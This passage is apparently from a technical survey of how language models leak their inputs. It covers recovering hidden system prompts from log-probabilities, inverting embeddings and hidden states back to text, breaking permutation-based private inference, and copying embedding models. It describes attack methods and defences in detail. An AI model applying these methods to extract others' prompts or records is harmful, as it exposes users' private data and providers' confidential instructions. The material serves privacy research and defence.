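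Because attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, changing any word of a hidden prompt can change every logit that follows. Most of these changes are too small to affect which token has the highest logit.

Suppose two airlines run chatbots on the same model. One has the hidden prompt "Be polite and never discuss refunds", and the other has "Be polite and never discuss delays". A customer types "Can you help me?" and the model computes these invented probabilities for the first word of its reply.

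| Next token | "Never discuss refunds" | "Never discuss delays" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sure | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Refund | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |
| Delay | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

At a temperature of zero, both replies begin with "Yes", so the customer learns nothing about the hidden prompt from that word. The customer can learn something from the log-probability of "Refund", because that token is 40 times as likely under the first prompt as under the second.

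In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether real models keep such traces. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word near the start of each with a synonym, and compared Llama 2 7B's next-token distributions before and after the change. They calculated the KL divergence, which weights each token by its probability and so mostly reflects the likely tokens. They also counted the bits that differed between the two distributions at 16-bit precision. As the text after the swapped word grew longer, the KL divergence could fall to zero, but many bits still differed. Much of the remaining information about the early word was in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never produce.

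The hidden state is large enough to hold this information. Specifying a 64-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most about 960 bits, while 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. This capacity doesn't show that a model preserves the prompt, or that anyone can decode it.

### Training a model to recover the prompt

Morris and colleagues used the term "language model inversion" for recovering a prompt from a model's output. They fine-tuned T5-base, a text-to-text model with 222 million parameters, to do this from a single next-token distribution from Llama 2 7B. They took the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities, cut the list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, and passed each piece through a small network that turned it into a vector like those T5 uses for words. T5 then generated a prediction of the prompt.

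The inverter was trained on 2.33 million prompts, most of them short instructions, each paired with the distribution that Llama 2 produced after it. It recovered 27 percent of held-out prompts exactly from the base model, which was trained only to continue text, and 23 percent from the chat version, which was also trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

Two overlap scores give credit for partial recovery. Token F1 combines the share of guessed tokens that are correct with the share of true tokens that the guess includes, and BLEU measures how many short sequences of words match. On a scale of 0 to 100, the inverter scored 78 on token F1 and 59 on BLEU for the base model, and 76 and 58 for the chat model.

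Partial recoveries usually had the right topic and sentence structure but the wrong names. In one case, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* came back as the same kind of question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. Morris and colleagues also inserted personal details into prompts and measured how often the inverter recovered them. It recovered countries in 76 to 87 percent of cases, but first names in only 3 to 6 percent and surnames in 1 or 2 percent. A recovered prompt can therefore have a high overlap score but lack the words that matter most for privacy.

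The inverter did worse on prompts unlike its training data. It recovered 8 percent of programming requests exactly from the chat model, and 7 percent of prompts from a collection that Anthropic had used to study helpful and harmless behaviour. Morris and colleagues also tried asking the model to reveal its prompt. The best of their 20 requests recovered 37 percent of the held-back prompts exactly from the base model, more than the inverter did. None of the requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat model, so inversion had its clearest advantage where the model had been further trained not to repeat its instructions.

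Few services return all 32,000 probabilities. For a service that returns only the chosen token but accepts logit bias, Morris and colleagues recovered the probabilities by searching for the bias at which each token becomes the output. Carlini and colleagues later adapted this search to recover weights. The search takes one query per token for each bit of precision, or about half a million queries for Llama 2 at 16 bits. If the service also returns the top two log-probabilities, one query per token is enough. Morris and colleagues tested the search on a local copy of Llama 2 set up to behave like a commercial API, not on a live service.

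The inverter does much worse with a short list of probabilities than with the full distribution. In a smaller version of the experiment, it scored 38.5 BLEU with the full distribution, 21.4 with the 1,000 most likely tokens and 8.0 with the top 100. With the top 10 it scored 4.6, no better than with one token. The top 1,000 tokens held 98 percent of the probability on average, so about half of the total drop came from removing tokens that together held 2 percent.

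### Using several steps of the reply

This first method used only the distribution for the first token of the reply, partly because full distributions take a lot of resources to collect and store. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) reduced this burden by exploiting the low-rank structure of logits. With *d* + 1 log-probabilities, where *d* is the model's width, a user can usually compress the full distribution into the final hidden state, in unknown coordinates. These coordinates are the same for every prompt, so an inverter can learn to use them. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used about 100 extra tokens because some tokens' logits are nearly redundant.

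For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would reduce the number of log-probabilities needed at each step from 100,277 to about 4,600, based on the earlier estimate of the model's width. Someone could then collect 21 steps of a reply for less than the price of one full distribution. Nazir and colleagues gave the inverter a sequence of these compressed vectors, one for each token of the reply. Later steps help because a reply often repeats or paraphrases the prompt, and words near the end of a prompt may not affect the reply until several tokens in. In one example, the word "afraid" in a prompt became recoverable only when the reply reached "fear".

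The table below gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only method, output-to-prompt, is an earlier inverter that takes sampled replies as input, without probabilities.

| Method | Input | Held-back instructions | Programming requests | Anthropic's collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, tuned for this model | One full distribution | 23% | 8% | 7% |
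| Output-to-prompt | Text only | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| Nazir and colleagues, one step | One compressed distribution | 24% | 3% | 2% |
| Nazir and colleagues, 64 steps | 64 compressed distributions | 51% | 61% | 13% |

With one step, the new method is theoretically equivalent to the old one and performs about as well as the old one's untuned version. The improvement comes almost entirely from the extra steps. Surprisingly, an inverter trained on 32 steps did better when given 64. The method worked less well against a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered 33 percent of the held-back instructions with up to 32 steps. Nazir and colleagues suspected that this model's more thorough safety training made inversion harder.

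System prompts, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover. The 64-step inverter had token F1 scores of 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89 on ordinary instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. An inverter with those scores can reveal a system prompt's subject and some of its vocabulary, but probably not a business's exact wording.

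An inverter is also specific to the model that produced its training data. To build one, an attacker has to run many prompts of their own through the target model and record the probabilities. Nazir and colleagues adapted their Llama 2 inverter to Mistral 7B without retraining it, and it scored an F1 of 38 on ordinary instructions. Output-to-prompt scored 61 in the same test, perhaps because it works from text, which has fewer features peculiar to one model.

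The method needs the log-probabilities of the same few thousand tokens at every step, so a provider can block it by removing logit bias. OpenAI's narrower change only makes the method more expensive. Nazir and colleagues argued that providers should not rely on cost or on training the model to keep secrets, since neither had prevented inversion in their tests.

### What a yes-or-no answer reveals about an image

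Recovering a whole prompt is hard, and someone may want to know only one fact about the input, such as whether a photograph contains a person. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied this kind of leakage. They showed a picture to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and asked a question of the form "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then tried to predict other properties of the picture from the numbers the model computed to produce the first word of its answer.

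The main tests used 2,400 computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR dataset. Each scene contained between three and ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The researchers repeated the tests on copies of the scenes with increasing noise or blur, and on ordinary photographs from a second dataset, MSCOCO. The three models were Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

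To measure leakage, they trained linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of their inputs. The probes used one of three inputs:

- **Hidden states.** These come from inside the model, and Fedzechkina and colleagues reported results for the most informative layer.
- **Tuned-lens trajectories.** A tuned lens is a trained formula that converts the hidden state at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. The trajectory shows how the logits for "yes" and "no" change from layer to layer.
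- **Final logits.** The number of logits ranged from two to 15*L*, where *L* is the number of layers, between 33 and 41 depending on the model. Each set contained the tokens with the highest peak logits in the training data.

The first two require access to the model's internals, but some commercial APIs provide part of the third. The table gives the accuracy for the object named in the question, using Qwen3-VL.

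| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| Trajectory of "yes" and "no" | 62% | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 37% | 50% | 56% |
| Top *L* logits | 84% | 87% | 62% | 73% |
| Top 2*L* logits | 85% | 98% | 71% | 81% |
| Top 15*L* logits | 85% | 100% | 82% | 87% |
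| Top 15*L*, with only 20 visible per answer | 48% | 64% | 61% | 67% |

Two logits reveal little beyond the answer because they mostly measure how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no", and many scenes produce the same preference. For example, a clear view of a small rubber sphere and a slightly blurred view of a large metal one might both give "yes" a probability of 0.9. Each additional logit is a different weighted sum of the same hidden state, so it can separate scenes that the first two cannot. With enough logits, a probe approaches the accuracy it would have with the full hidden state.

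A trajectory of two tokens through *L* layers contains 2*L* numbers, as many as the top 2*L* final logits. The trajectory and the final logits were about equally informative for most properties, but the final logits were better for colour. If a developer withholds internal states but allows unlimited log-probabilities, those log-probabilities can therefore reveal nearly as much about the named object as the predictions at every layer.

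Some of the high scores are less alarming because the probes may only be recovering words from the question. Every question named the shape, and most included an adjective such as a colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated the properties mentioned in the question from those that were not. The probes predicted the mentioned properties more accurately, but also predicted the unmentioned ones well from about *L*/2 logits, or around 20. For instance, if the question was about a blue sphere, the logits could also indicate whether it was metal or rubber.

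Information about objects not mentioned in the question was harder to recover. Guesses at the number of other objects in a CLEVR scene were off by 2.0 on average. Using Qwen3-VL's top two logits reduced this error only to 1.8, while using the top 15*L* reduced it to 0.8. The best hidden state reduced it to 0.6. For the MSCOCO photographs, the researchers asked about one kind of object and tried to predict whether the image also contained a person, as about half did. Accuracy was 50 percent with the top two logits, 73 percent with the top 2*L* and 92 percent with the top 13*L*.

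These results assume that the observer can see every logit in the set. Fedzechkina and colleagues also simulated a more realistic API, which returns only the 20 highest values for each answer, by replacing every other value with the lowest visible one. Colour accuracy fell from 85 to 48 percent with Qwen3-VL, and was 56 percent with LLaVA and 36 percent with Llama. For the presence of a person, the three models' scores were between 58 and 62 percent with the larger sets, not far above chance. An ordinary list of 20 therefore does leak information, but only weakly for the kind of detail that would matter most to privacy. Asking several questions about the same image might strengthen the leak, and so might logit bias, if the service lets a user apply it to bring hidden tokens into the list.

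To train a probe, an attacker would have to submit images whose contents they already know to the same model and record the logits for each. This isn't a large obstacle. In two CLEVR tests, accuracy began to level off after about 5,000 queries, and 100 were enough to beat guessing, even with only 20 visible logits. But each probe is trained for one question chosen in advance, so an observer who hadn't trained one to detect people would not learn from the logits that a person was in the photograph.

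A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. Blurring an image often changed the models' answers from "yes" to "no", so information about blur had an obvious connection with the decision. The material of a sphere had no obvious connection, and Fedzechkina and colleagues noted that such properties don't in practice change the probability of "yes". Presence alone doesn't explain the model's behaviour, but it is enough to matter for access decisions, because an observer can exploit information that has no effect on the answer.

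Failure to find information is also weak evidence that it is absent. The April 2026 version of the study used small neural networks as probes, and their accuracy for colour fell to 12 percent, no better than guessing, with the top 15*L* logits. Linear probes in the revised version reached 85 percent with the same number of logits, so the earlier probes had presumably trained badly. With the top two logits, however, the neural networks predicted the amount of noise better than the linear probes did, with an error of 0.24 compared with 0.78, where guessing gives 1.00.

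### Log-probabilities compared with repeated sampling

A user who sees only text can estimate the same probabilities by sending the same prompt many times at a temperature of 1 and counting the results. The cost depends on how rare the token is. After *n* samples, the typical relative error for a token with probability *p* is

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

In the airline example, estimating the 0.90 for "Yes" to within 10 percent takes about 11 samples. Estimating the 0.0004 for "Refund" to the same precision takes about 250,000. Telling the two hidden prompts apart takes fewer, because in 10,000 samples "Refund" should appear about four times under the first prompt and probably not at all under the second.

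Sampling therefore works reasonably well for a probe that needs the relative probabilities of a few common answers, but badly for an inverter that depends on thousands of rare tokens. Morris and colleagues found that their logit-bias search produced useful inversions with fewer queries than sampling, because the rare tokens almost never appeared in the samples.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared the cost of using log-probabilities and text for another task, detecting whether a provider had changed its model. Their method sent the letter "x", requested one token of output, and compared the average log-probabilities from ten such queries with ten from an earlier date. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at detecting small changes to open models, while a method that compared 50-token replies to 25 prompts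 scored 0.67. Running each test hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with text. The ratio of about 1,000 applies only to this task, but it gives an idea of how much information a service discards when it returns just the chosen token.

Log-probabilities from live services are also noisy. Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the values fluctuated around an average, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. Repeating a query and averaging the results reduces the noise. The inversion experiments used open models that the researchers ran themselves, so they provide little evidence of how well an inverter would work with noisy values.

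Log-probabilities may be more widely available than Finlayson and colleagues suggested when they named OpenAI as the only major provider still offering them. Chauvin and colleagues found them at 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. These endpoints included every available xAI model and returned 5 to 20 values per token. Fedzechkina and colleagues listed Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those that return 20.

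Withholding probabilities does not fully protect a prompt, because the words of a reply also contain information about it. Morris and colleagues had suggested that the only foolproof defence was to return text alone at a temperature of zero, and their own text-based inverter supported this by recovering no prompts exactly. Output-to-prompt later recovered 21 percent of the held-back instructions from Llama 2 Chat, although it needs about 64 replies for each prompt. The number of replies an attacker can get depends on the target. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an observer in a shared computing system, who sees one reply to someone else's prompt, from the user of a web service, who can add different questions to the same system prompt and collect as many replies as the service allows. A temperature of zero does not stop the web user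 from collecting these replies.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, proposed an inverter that needs only one reply. They trained a language model from scratch to predict text backwards, using text generated by the target model, and then trained it briefly on prompts paired with the target's replies. Given a new reply, the inverter generates words that might have come before it. They reported higher token-level scores than earlier methods in tests on open models, including Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 2 7B. But many prompts can lead to the same reply, and they count any prompt that produces a similar reply as a success. An attacker could use such a prompt to imitate a rival's chatbot without learning what the rival's system prompt says.

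## From embeddings and hidden states back to text

Search systems store documents as embeddings, and some auditing tools and shared computing arrangements pass a model's hidden states from one organisation to another. In both cases, someone receives vectors computed from text they may not be entitled to read. Researchers have recovered short passages word for word from embeddings and much longer prompts from hidden states. The most accurate methods for hidden states need the model's weights and a separate vector for every token.

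### Recovering a text from its embedding

A company that wants to search its documents by meaning can convert each one into a vector, called an embedding, and store the vectors with an outside database service while keeping the text to itself. The service finds the stored vector closest to that of a search query and returns the matching document's number. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) asked whether the service could reconstruct the text from the vectors.

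Their method, Vec2Text, assumes that the attacker can query the embedding model that produced the vector. It works by repeated correction:

1. A trained model guesses a text from the target vector.
2. The embedding model converts the guess into a vector.
3. A second trained model, the corrector, takes the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the guessed text, and generates a revised text.
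4. The attacker embeds the revision and repeats the correction, for up to 50 rounds in the tests.

Cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, measures how close each guess is. For a one-sentence biography of the German artist Nabo Gass, the first guess got the birth date and birthplace wrong and had a similarity of 0.85. The third guess was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

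The comparison in step 2 accounts for most of the method's success. After 50 rounds on 32-token passages, a corrector that used the comparison recovered 52 percent of them exactly, while one that revised the text without embedding each guess recovered 4 percent. Starting from random tokens instead of a good first guess worked almost as well. Morris and colleagues got their best results, shown below, by keeping several candidate texts at each round.

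| Embedding model | Average length | Exact recovery | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 92% | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 61% | 96 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8% | 84 |

The rate of exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer, but many of the words are still recovered. Token F1 was between 52 and 65 on passages of about 127 tokens from collections unlike the training data. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, although companies commonly embed much longer ones.

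They also tested Vec2Text on 32-token extracts from clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with invented names. It recovered 89 percent of full names and reproduced 26 percent of the extracts exactly. By contrast, the method that inverted Llama 2's output probabilities did worst on names, although the two experiments used different models and texts.

Adding random noise to the stored vectors is a simple defence. Morris and colleagues added noise to every entry of GTR-base's vectors and measured the effect on search and reconstruction. They scored search from 0 to 1, based on how high the relevant documents ranked among the first ten results.

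| Noise per entry | Search score | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The middle noise level looks like a good tradeoff, since it reduces search quality by 2 percent and prevents most of the reconstruction. This is probably because search only has to distinguish different documents, while exact inversion must distinguish sentences that differ only by a comma. But the attacker in this test had trained only on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues warned that training on noisy vectors might restore some accuracy, and that a failed reconstruction can still reveal more general information, such as the area of medicine.

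### Newer embedding models

Embedding models newer than those Vec2Text first targeted are also vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same kind of inverter and corrector for two current commercial services and for GTR-base. They tested each on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about a dozen words, and ignored differences in capitalisation.

| Embedding model | Vector length | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
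|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 768 | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 1,024 | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 24.5% | 47.4% |

These rates are well below the 92 percent in the earlier table, even though the texts are shorter. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, kept one candidate at a time and tested on material unlike the training passages. A more thorough search would probably recover more. Recovery rises with vector length across the three models, as expected if longer vectors hold more detail, but three models trained once each can't establish that. The health-related texts were questions, often with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so their high score does not apply to patient records.

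Training the two models for OpenAI's service took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two methods by other researchers that need less preparation, ALGEN and Zero2Text. With ALGEN, the attacker trains a text generator on their own embedding model and then learns a linear map from the victim's vectors to their own. Zero2Text needs no advance training. A ready-made language model proposes sentences, and the attacker refines a linear map between the two embedding spaces during the search. Both methods still require the attacker to query the victim's embedding model.

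### Translating vectors from an unknown model

An attacker who steals a database may not know which model produced its vectors, or may not have access to that model. Two embedding models can give the same sentence unrelated vectors, so an inverter built for one won't work on the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating one model's vectors into another's. It doesn't need any text that both models have embedded, or any queries to the unknown model.

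The method relies on a conjecture that networks trained for the same purpose on the same type of data arrive at a common underlying structure. An invoice should be closer to a receipt than to a love letter in any good embedding space, even if the coordinates differ. With enough vectors, the pattern of distances might be distinctive enough to align one space with another, as someone could align two unlabelled maps of the same coastline.

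Vec2vec learns this alignment from two separate sets of vectors, one from the unknown model and one from a model the attacker controls. Its networks translate each vector into a shared space and out again. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make that harder. The translator is also penalized if a vector changes after a round trip between the spaces, or if translation alters the similarities between vectors. When any one of these parts was removed, the accuracy of translating vectors of GTE, an open embedding model, into those of GTR fell from 91 percent to zero.

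Accuracy is how often the translated vector is closest to the right document among 8,192 candidates. Jha and colleagues trained on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different Wikipedia-based texts. Accuracy was between 82 and 100 percent for pairs of ordinary text-embedding models. When translating from GTE to GTR, training with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model gave 81 percent accuracy, but 10,000 gave only 1 percent. A small stolen database would therefore be much harder to translate.

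Results also depended on the subject matter. When the two models had different architectures, accuracy on medical records fell to between 1 and 60 percent. Translation also worked less well between text models and CLIP, which was trained partly on images.

Translating vectors helps an attacker only if the result reveals something about the documents. Jha and colleagues compared each medical record's translated vector with 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether at least one of the ten closest was correct. For models with different architectures, this succeeded in 9 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 20 percent for untranslated vectors. An attacker with the right embedding model would have succeeded in 76 to 100 percent of cases.

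They also ran translated vectors from 50 company emails through an existing inverter and used GPT-4o to judge whether each output revealed information about the original. Up to 80 percent did by its judgment, depending on the pair of models. In one case, a message about an expense report ready for approval came back as a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". Such outputs can expose topics and sometimes names, but they fall far short of the word-for-word recovery Vec2Text achieves with access to the right model.

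### Whether a hidden state identifies its prompt

An embedding model compresses a text on purpose. A language model might seem to discard information as well, because several of its operations can give the same output for different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argued that the model as a whole almost never does this to its prompts. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. If *s* and *s*′ are two prompts and *r*(*s*) is the final hidden state at the last token of *s*, their theorem says that

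*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s*′)

with probability one, under these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws only on earlier ones, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with sharp corners.
- Its weights start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
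- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the prompts as fixed and the weights as variable. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set. For example, *w*² − 4 is zero only at *w* = 2 and *w* = −2, and a random real number has no chance of being either. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that for every pair of prompts, some setting of the weights gives different states, so the distance cannot be zero everywhere. They then proved that gradient steps can't compress a spread-out range of possible weights into the thin set where the two states are equal.

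Someone can still build a model that breaks the rule, for example by giving two tokens the same input embedding. To look for collisions in real models, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts and compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states. They counted a pair as a collision if the two states were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and they found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results, by their count more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions.

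These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the theorem assumes that numbers have unlimited precision. A stored hidden state has a fixed number of bits. For example, a state with 4,096 dimensions at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. The exact guarantee therefore cannot hold for long prompts on an actual computer. Most of those prompts would be gibberish, so this doesn't make collisions between real documents likely.

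### From uniqueness to recovery

We can know that only one prompt fits a hidden state without knowing how to find that prompt. Similarly, only one pair of primes multiplies to 2,021,027, but finding the pair takes more work than multiplying it, and for very large primes nobody knows a practical method on ordinary computers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that, for language models, injectivity guarantees a single correct answer but does not remove the difficulty of computing it.

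Recovering the text is easy if the attacker has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker can run each token in the vocabulary through the model and see which one produces the observed state. Once the first token is known, the same search finds the second, and so on. For GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, recovering a 20-token prompt this way takes at most about a million trials. Searching all possible 20-token prompts for one that matches the last state alone would take about 10⁹⁴ trials.

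Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, follows this procedure and uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took more than an hour. The researchers left an efficient method that uses only the last state for future work.

That gap limits what the theorem means for log-probability access. A customer can reconstruct the final hidden state from log-probabilities, and in principle that state identifies the provider's hidden prompt, even if its coordinates are unknown. But the customer has only the states that lead to visible tokens and, for a commercial model, lacks the weights, so they still need a trained inverter. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) takes this approach with a single state of 2,048 numbers.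 It expands the state into 48 vectors, and a trained model reconstructs the prompt's meaning from them.

### Prompts shared with outside computing services

Hidden states leave the user's control whenever several organisations run a model together. For example, a hospital without enough hardware for a large model might pay outside services to do the computation. Cryptographic methods can hide the hospital's prompts from these services, but they are thousands of times slower than ordinary computation. Three faster schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, let the services see hidden states, but only with their entries shuffled. Their designers argued that nobody could undo the shuffle by trial and error, because the 4,096 entries of a typical state can be ordered in more than 10^13,000 ways.

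Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to undo the shuffling. They first recovered prompts from unshuffled states with the same position-by-position search as SipIt, using a language model to put likely tokens first. This cut the search to about 100 candidates per position, and a 50-token prompt took around two minutes. At six depths, they exactly recovered all of 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens from Gemma-2-2B and at least 99.7 percent from Llama-3.1-8B.

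To deal with shuffled entries, they sorted both the observed state and each candidate state before comparing them. For instance, (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and its shuffled version (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). Sorting discards the order of the entries, but the values alone still distinguished almost every candidate.

Some schemes also shuffle the positions of the tokens. An attacker can still recover the original order, because only one state depends on a single token, only one on exactly two, and so on. The attacker can compare each one-token candidate with every observed state, remove the match and continue with the next token. When a scheme used both kinds of shuffling, Thomas and colleagues recovered 97.6 to 99.9 percent of prompts exactly.

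To show that STIP and Centaur were secure, their designers argued mathematically that a shuffled state has, on average, a weaker statistical relationship with the input than a single random weighted sum of the input's entries does. They assumed that nobody could recover an input from one such number. Thomas and colleagues objected that one number can be enough to choose between known candidates if the attacker can calculate the same number for each, which a measure of average correlation does not rule out.

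The attack works only if the attacker can run the model, or the shuffled version that the scheme supplies, and the model processes text in one direction. STIP and Centaur withhold the table that converts tokens into vectors, but many models use the same matrix for their output projection, which the computing service has. If a model uses separate matrices, the service could build up its own table from the requests it handles.

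### Noise, rounding and secret mixing

Small errors do not stop the search, because the attacker can choose the closest candidate instead of requiring an exact match. Thomas and colleagues had to do this even without a defence, since the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that recovery remains exact as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two candidate states that are closest together. If three tokens gave states at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, an error of less than 2 could never make the wrong one closest, while an error of 3 could make the attacker mistake the first token for the second. A wrong token also spoils later comparisons, because they depend on the tokens already recovered.

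The same reasoning applies to rounding. If a service rounds each of 4,096 entries to the nearest multiple of *q*, the total error is at most 32*q*. If the two closest candidates are 0.62 apart, rounding to steps finer than about 0.01 would still allow exact recovery. Nikolaou and colleagues tested compressed models, but they rounded the weights rather than the states that an attacker sees, so their tests don't settle how well rounding works as a defence.

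The attack is guaranteed to succeed when errors stay within these limits, but it can also succeed when they are larger. Random noise spread over 4,096 dimensions typically has only a sixty-fourth of its length in any one direction, so it can be much larger than the proven limit before a wrong token looks closer than the right one. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the attack paper, reports that the attack remained effective against several noise-based defences. Noise did more damage to Vec2Text, which has to reconstruct a whole passage from one vector, whereas an attacker with a state for every position has to identify only one token from each.

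A stronger defence removes the information needed for a match. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas and colleagues proposed Cascade, which divides the positions among several parties so that none holds the full sequence. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) instead multiplies the matrix of hidden states *H* by a secret matrix *A*, so an observer sees only *U* = *AH*. If the states followed a bell-shaped distribution, infinitely many pairs of *A* and *H* would fit the same observation, and even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not tell which was correct. But real hidden states have more structure because those from one text are correlated, which may give a trained attacker a way to separate *A* from *H*.

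### Auditors without the weights

An auditor may receive hidden states without the weights or the text, for example to run tools that read those states to detect factual errors or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who saves the states and later tries to recover users' prompts from them.

Researchers who had the model's weights searched for input vectors that would produce the observed hidden states, then chose the tokens closest to those vectors. They recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 of 87. An auditor without the weights can submit their own texts, record the resulting states and train a model to translate states into text. This second method reached an F1 of 82 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but it works less well if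 the users' prompts are unlike the auditor's. Many models are derived from public ones, so the auditor might also be able to identify the original model and use its weights as a substitute.

Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including rounding, added noise and randomly dropping values. None stopped the attack that works without access to the model's weights unless it also badly damaged the model's usefulness. A developer who lets an auditor read activations from real users' conversations should therefore assume that the auditor can also read much of the conversations. Running the audit on test prompts would avoid that exposure, since the auditor already knows the text.

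### What an embedding service reveals about the main model

The attacks on embeddings described so far recover a customer's text. The same vectors may also reveal something about the provider's flagship language model, depending on how the provider built the embedding service. If it trained the embedding model separately, the vectors depend on different weights and contain no direct information about the flagship's. They may still reflect training data or design choices that the two models share.

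*Gemini Embedding* (2025) describes a closer relationship, in which Google initialised the embedding model with Gemini's weights and then trained it further. Google also changed how the model processes text. Each position can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The model then averages the resulting vectors, and a new, randomly initialised projection converts the average to the length that customers receive.

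Because of these changes, the returned vector differs somewhat from anything the flagship computes. Averaging removes the separate states that a position-by-position search needs, and two-way attention breaks the search's assumption that the first state depends only on the first token. Because of the further training, even a perfect copy of the embedding model would not contain Gemini's current weights, though it might contain weights close to those of the model Google started from.

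The embedding model's internal width could leak more easily. If the returned vectors were longer than that width, they would lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and a customer could measure its dimension with the same rank argument that works for logits. That would reveal the width of the embedding model and presumably of the Gemini model it came from. Otherwise, the calculation gives only the vectors' length, which every customer already knows. None of the studies described here measures leakage from an embedding service to a flagship model, so the size of this risk is unknown.

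The embedding model is easier to copy. A customer can submit a large collection of texts and train a new model to return the same vectors. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) applies this form of distillation to commercial services, using only the one vector each service returns per text. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work by Adam Dziedzic and others, who found that copying sentence encoders this way works well and is hard for a provider to prevent. The training data is cheap, since embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

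A copy of the embedding model could also help someone invert stolen embeddings. Vec2Text queries the embedding model at every round of correction, and Morris and colleagues suggested that an attacker could query a copy instead. The provider could then no longer stop the attack by closing the attacker's account, although errors in the copy would act like noise and probably make exact recovery harder.

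## From activations, gradients and published weights to withheld weights

Hidden states can reveal both the text a model is processing and the weights that produced those states. Bucknall and Trager claim that activations approximately reveal a model's weights. They give no experiment to support this, but for most of a transformer's weights it follows from linear algebra, as long as the user can read activations at the right points.

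### Reading both sides of a linear layer

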